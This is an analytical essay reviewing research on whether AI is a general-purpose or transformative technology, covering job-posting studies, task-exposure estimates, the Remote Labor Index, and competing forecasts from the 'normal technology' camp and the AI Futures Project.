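DeSantis (2024), in *Is AI a General Purpose Technology?*, looked beyond patents to start-ups, investment, scientific publications and national AI strategies, and concluded that AI already qualifies. Many of these figures are cumulative totals, which cannot fall. If 100 start-ups appear in one year and 10 in the next, the total rises to 110 even though the number of new start-ups has fallen by 90 per cent. Start-ups and investment also reflect investors' expectations, which may differ from what customers end up using.

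*Could Machine Learning Be a General Purpose Technology?* (Goldfarb, Taska and Teodoridis, 2023) compared emerging technologies using the skills employers sought in online job postings, which give some indication of actual use. It concluded that machine learning, together with related data-science technologies, was relatively likely to be general-purpose. This method can identify a candidate early, because employers advertise for skills long before historians can assess a technology's effects.

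*GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) estimates how much work language models could affect. It counts a task as exposed if a model could at least halve the time it takes without lowering quality. People and OpenAI's GPT-4 both rated the tasks that make up American occupations. About 80 per cent of workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19 per cent had at least half exposed.

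A language model alone could speed up about 15 per cent of all tasks this much. With extra software built around the model, the share rose to between 47 and 56 per cent. The gap roughly indicates innovational complementarity, since most of the potential depended on software that other people had yet to write. But the ratings are judgements about what models could do, made when GPT-4 was new, and do not measure how firms used the models.

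In the OECD paper *Is generative AI a General Purpose Technology?*, Calvino, Haerle and Liu (2025) reviewed the theory and early evidence and added some descriptive analysis. They found that generative AI appears to have all three of the usual features, and concluded that it has "considerable potential to qualify" as a general-purpose technology. They expect any large productivity gains to come mainly from the inventions it prompts in other industries.

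These studies agree more than one would expect from their data, but some of their evidence is now largely out of date. About a quarter of American businesses use AI, and it has improved faster than most of these researchers could have assumed. The case that AI is a general-purpose technology is still weakest on innovational complementarity. Establishing this would require evidence that firms in other industries are inventing more because of AI, which neither patent classes nor ratings of tasks can provide.

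### The case for a different label

In *Artificial Intelligence's New Clothes?*, Vannuccini and Prytkova (2021) concluded that AI was "not exactly" a general-purpose technology. They preferred to call it a large technical system, a concept Hughes developed from the history of electricity supply. In their account, AI consists of algorithms, computing power, data and the setting in which a system works, all of which develop together.

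Vannuccini and Prytkova's main objection was that AI had many uses but few firms used it much. In 2019, AI jobs made up 2.4 per cent of American job postings in the information sector, the highest share of any sector, and 0.1 per cent in construction. In 2017, only 2.8 per cent of firms were using or testing machine learning. Goldfarb and colleagues reached a more favourable verdict from job postings because they compared the spread of AI skills with that of other technologies, while Vannuccini and Prytkova looked at the share of hiring that involved AI skills. But the number of specialists is a poor measure of how much an industry relies on a technology, since all shops use electricity but few employ an electrician.

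The adoption figures are out of date, but the objection still partly holds, because most firms that use AI use it in only a few of their functions. The argument that AI has close substitutes also partly holds. Vannuccini and Prytkova pointed out that firms could return to their earlier methods, which were often more reliable. That is still true for much office work. The argument is weaker where nobody would have attempted the work without AI. For example, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new models helped its engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible.

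Several other arguments no longer hold. Vannuccini and Prytkova described neural networks as tied to particular tasks, with rare exceptions, but one language model can now write a contract, translate it and build a website. They also thought that AI mostly replaced older software, not workers. That was a fair description of systems that recommended products, but it does not fit agents that complete whole projects that clients used to pay freelancers to do.

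Delays in adopting AI were once expected to come mainly from the supply side, because developers had to acquire data and hardware and hire skilled staff before they had anything to sell. Developers still compete for chips, but a firm can now rent a general model and start using it the same day. The longer delay comes from training staff and reorganising work, as it did with electric motors.

Their observation about how AI improves has held up best. A self-driving car needs more accurate algorithms and chips that are faster and use less battery power. A hospital needs models whose conclusions doctors can understand, and the developers of those models need access to medical records. Progress therefore depends on several industries, and a shortage in one can hold back the rest.

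AI's improvement as a system is a poor reason to withhold the label "general-purpose", because electricity also improved as a system and is the standard example of a general-purpose technology. Vannuccini and Prytkova argue that AI goes beyond a general-purpose technology because it takes part in invention itself. That argument has become stronger since 2021, but it is also a poor reason to withhold the label. Baily and colleagues see no conflict in a technology being both general-purpose and a method of invention.

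### What happened to the examples for each level

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone gave examples of AI for each of their three levels of transformation, and described those for the middle level as "examples rather than predictions". For the narrow level they chose surveillance and autonomous weapons, including swarms of drones, and thought that wider use of existing technology might be enough to reach it. Both surveillance and autonomous weapons have spread since then. Whether the changes are practically irreversible is much less certain, because even the best evidence on AI surveillance covers only a few years.

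For the middle level, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone named offline reinforcement learning and larger language models. In reinforcement learning, a system usually tries different actions and receives rewards for good results. Experimenting on patients would be dangerous, so a system learning to treat them can instead learn offline, from records of past decisions. The main difficulty is that the records may contain few examples of the action the system comes to rate highest. If doctors almost never prescribed a high dose of some drug, a few lucky recoveries could make the high dose look best. Conservative Q-learning, one method that Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone found promising, lowers the system's estimates of how well an action will work if that action rarely appears in the records.

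Offline learning has not so far brought the automation of business and medical decisions that some thought possible. Reinforcement learning became important largely through language models instead. Developers have the models attempt tasks, such as writing a program, and reward the attempts that succeed. Trial and error is acceptable there because a program that fails in training, unlike a bad medical decision, does not harm a patient.

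Language models did much better. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone correctly expected that people would be able to work with computers through ordinary language and, citing evidence, that models would keep improving as developers made them larger. But language models have not yet had the effects that define middle-level change. The key sign the two researchers chose was a rise in productivity across the economy, and American productivity is growing only slightly faster than its long-run average. Most firms could also still stop using language models if they had to.

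For the radical level, they imagined joining language models to decision-making systems and improving the result until it could replace most jobs. They also thought AI might automate substantial parts of science. Both developments have begun. AI agents now take instructions in ordinary language and carry out long tasks. Anthropic reports that its newest models solved two open problems in black hole physics and formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, writing it so that a computer can check every step.

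AI is therefore developing some of the abilities associated with the highest level before it has produced the productivity gains associated with the middle level. A government that waited for those gains before preparing for radical change might start late.

### What the Remote Labor Index measures

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI can do paid work from start to finish. It uses 240 projects in fields such as architecture, video production and data analysis, mostly from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent receives the written brief and files, and human evaluators compare its work with the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects in which the agent's work is at least as good and a reasonable client would accept it.

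In October 2025 the best agent succeeded in 2.5 per cent of projects, or about 6. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that AI was far from able to do most economically valuable remote work. In November 2026 Anthropic reported a success rate of 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2, equivalent to nearly 100 projects, and about 21 per cent for both its Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

An increase like this can suddenly make AI worth using. Suppose a freelancer charges $200, and trying an agent first costs $40, mostly for someone's time to check the work. If the agent fails, the client hires the freelancer anyway:

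expected cost = 40 + (1 − success rate) × 200

| Success rate | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| 2.5% | $235 |
| 21% | $198 |
| 41.3% | $157 |

The client saves money only if the success rate is above 20 per cent. In this example, clients would have had no financial reason to try the agent in 2025, two of the 2026 models would barely be worth trying, and the best one would cut the cost by a fifth. Mazeika and colleagues' own measure of savings, autoflation, assumes that clients use the cheapest method that works for each project, so it leaves out the cost of failed attempts and of finding out which ones failed.

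The automation rate is the share of the index's projects that AI can do, not the share of all work. The index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and leaves out physical work, projects that require dealing with people, and work whose results take time to appear. Each brief also contains everything needed to finish the project, whereas employees often spend much of their time finding out what a client or manager wants.

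The rate also gives every project equal weight. A set of nine $200 projects and one $4,500 project would have about the same median and average price as the projects in the index. An agent that completed four of the $200 projects would have an automation rate of 40 per cent but earn only 13 per cent of the money.

Karnofsky's test about jobs and wages is also a test of capability, so progress on the index is relevant to it. But even a score of 100 per cent would not satisfy that test, because many jobs involve physical work or looking after people. The score is even less informative about the other criteria, because it does not depend on how much firms use the agents or whether they keep the people who could take over if the agents failed.

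### Three expectations for AI

Garfinkel thinks AI is becoming a general-purpose technology and could later become a revolutionary one. Wide use is evidence that AI is becoming general-purpose, but it is not enough to establish that AI will become revolutionary, which depends on how much of people's work it takes over.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer a second view in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They argue that AI is a tool people can and should keep under control, and that its largest economic and social effects will take decades. They also call electricity and the internet "normal" technologies, so the word does not imply that AI is unimportant.

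Narayanan and Kapoor treat the invention of new AI methods, the development of useful products, and people's decisions to adopt them as separate stages, each with its own speed limit. A laboratory might produce a model that reads medical scans well, another company might need two years to turn it into a reliable product, and hospitals might need ten more to change how they work. Even if the laboratory worked twice as fast, patients would see the effect only slightly sooner.

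Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan restated the position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), which also announced a new research organisation. They call advanced AI "a transformative general-purpose technology" and expect it to keep improving quickly, but still think that people and organisations will limit how fast society changes. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that keeping AI under control would not require drastic policies. The new essay calls for "dramatic institutional change", though mainly to adapt to AI rather than to control it.

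Kapoor and colleagues also criticise people who point to a bottleneck without asking whether it could be eased. If clinical trials will delay the drugs that AI helps to discover, they ask whether testing could become faster, for example through computer simulation. Their forecast of slow change is therefore partly conditional, because successful reforms would make change faster.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects much faster change. Its scenario, *AI 2027* by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), predicted that the impact of superhuman AI over the next decade would exceed that of the industrial revolution. When they published it, they considered 2027 the most likely year for artificial general intelligence to arrive, though their median estimates were somewhat later.

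The group's forecasts have moved since then:

- In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measured progress had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. They raised this to about 75 per cent in July.
- In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, reported that Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. A company reaches this milestone when it would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work.
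- In August, the forecasts became only slightly shorter, according to Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.
- In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, said they all expected a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down a good deal. At that point a company would rather have AI researchers alone than the best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

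The November change came mainly from an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR thought Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI alone speeds up progress 1.7 times, so that a year's progress takes about seven months. Their figure is consistent with multiplying the effects of the different causes, since 2 to the power of 0.8 is about 1.7. METR would not have been surprised by an overall rate from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one, for which the same calculation gives a speed-up from AI alone of 1.2 to 2.4 times.

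They used several methods to turn this evidence into a date.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how far AI has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extending the speed-up that staff report from using AI | Mid-2028 |
| Keeping the versions of the group's own model that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

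The methods agree fairly closely, but they are not independent. The METR estimate and the automation figures both concern Anthropic, so an error about the company could affect more than one result. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the group's own model gave less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up this large by November. That surprise is a good reason to expect faster progress than before, but also a reason to trust the model less. Selecting the versions that fit the new estimate will not correct the model if it misrepresents how AI speeds up research. Lifland and colleagues reached no firm conclusion about why it had failed.

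### Disagreements about thresholds and about facts

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that people disagree about transformative AI largely because they hold different views of history. Some of the dispute is about whether a machine can be intelligent at all, and some about how far ahead one can usefully predict. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, decline to forecast beyond the next stage of AI. They compare such forecasting to trying to predict electricity or computers at the start of the industrial revolution.

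Views also differ on whether technological progress levels off. Fisher and Severini describe the inventor Ray Kurzweil's argument that each technology's progress eventually slows, but another that improves faster replaces it, so overall progress keeps accelerating. Long extrapolations of this kind have a poor record. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams, extrapolating from the growth of coal mining, predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. The AI Futures Project extends recent data by a year or two rather than a century, so Adams's failure is only weak evidence against its forecast.

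The dispute is also partly about which threshold matters. The table applies the three views to three imaginary outcomes. Its judgments are inferences from what each view's proponents have written.

| Outcome | Garfinkel | "Normal technology" | AI Futures Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI spreads over 30 years and changes life about as much as electricity did | General-purpose, not revolutionary | Right | Wrong about timing and scale |
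| AI surpasses top experts at nearly every task by 2028, but organisations take 25 years to adopt it | General-purpose first, then revolutionary if it replaces most labour | Right about the pace of social change | Right about capability, wrong about impact within a decade |
| AI takes over AI research in 2027 and most human work by 2035 | Revolutionary | Wrong | Right |

In the first outcome, AI would be transformative by Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's middle definition but not by Karnofsky's, so people who agreed on what had happened could still disagree about whether to call AI transformative. In the second, both the "normal technology" camp and the AI Futures Project could claim to have been right, because the camp's main prediction was about society and the project's was about machines.

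Other disagreements are factual, and the most immediate is whether AI can do research without people. Kapoor and colleagues see a widening gap between tasks whose answers are easy to check and open-ended tasks. In their first trials of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the AI agents' papers. This result is compatible with METR's estimate, since AI can speed up research by writing code and running experiments while people choose the questions. But if agents still cannot produce research that experts accept by the end of 2027, the AI Futures Project's forecast will probably have failed.

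The Remote Labor Index is partial evidence against such a gap. Its projects have no answer that a computer can check, and Mazeika and colleagues found that even detailed scoring rules often missed whether a design met professional standards. Yet agents have improved at these projects rapidly. The projects differ from research, however, because a freelancer's brief describes the product the client wants, while a researcher has to decide what is worth finding out.

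The two camps also disagree about how long organisations will take to change once AI can do the work. The history of electricity and computers supports the slower estimate. It is a weaker guide to AI that could redesign a firm's procedures and train its staff, though someone would still have to give the AI permission. Researchers could start to settle this by choosing tasks that AI already does reliably and cheaply, and recording how many years pass before most organisations hand them to AI.

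The disagreement about control has the most direct consequences for policy. Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on course to make a superhuman AI researcher safe, and call for developers to pause or substantially slow work on the most advanced systems. Narayanan and Kapoor think drastic measures based on fear of superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. They prefer resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand failures and misuse. A government unsure who is right could pay for hospitals to practise working without AI, which would be useful on either view, but it would still have to choose whether to restrict the training of new models.

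*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) proposes tests for whether AI is breaking with the pattern of earlier technologies. One is whether AI systems substantially improve their own training without human oversight. Another is whether labour markets, schools and the law can adapt within years or are overwhelmed within months. AI could improve itself in this way without overwhelming institutions, for example if machines surpass experts but organisations adopt them slowly. By late 2026 AI was speeding up its own development, but people still directed the research, and employment had changed little outside a few groups, such as young workers in jobs exposed to AI.
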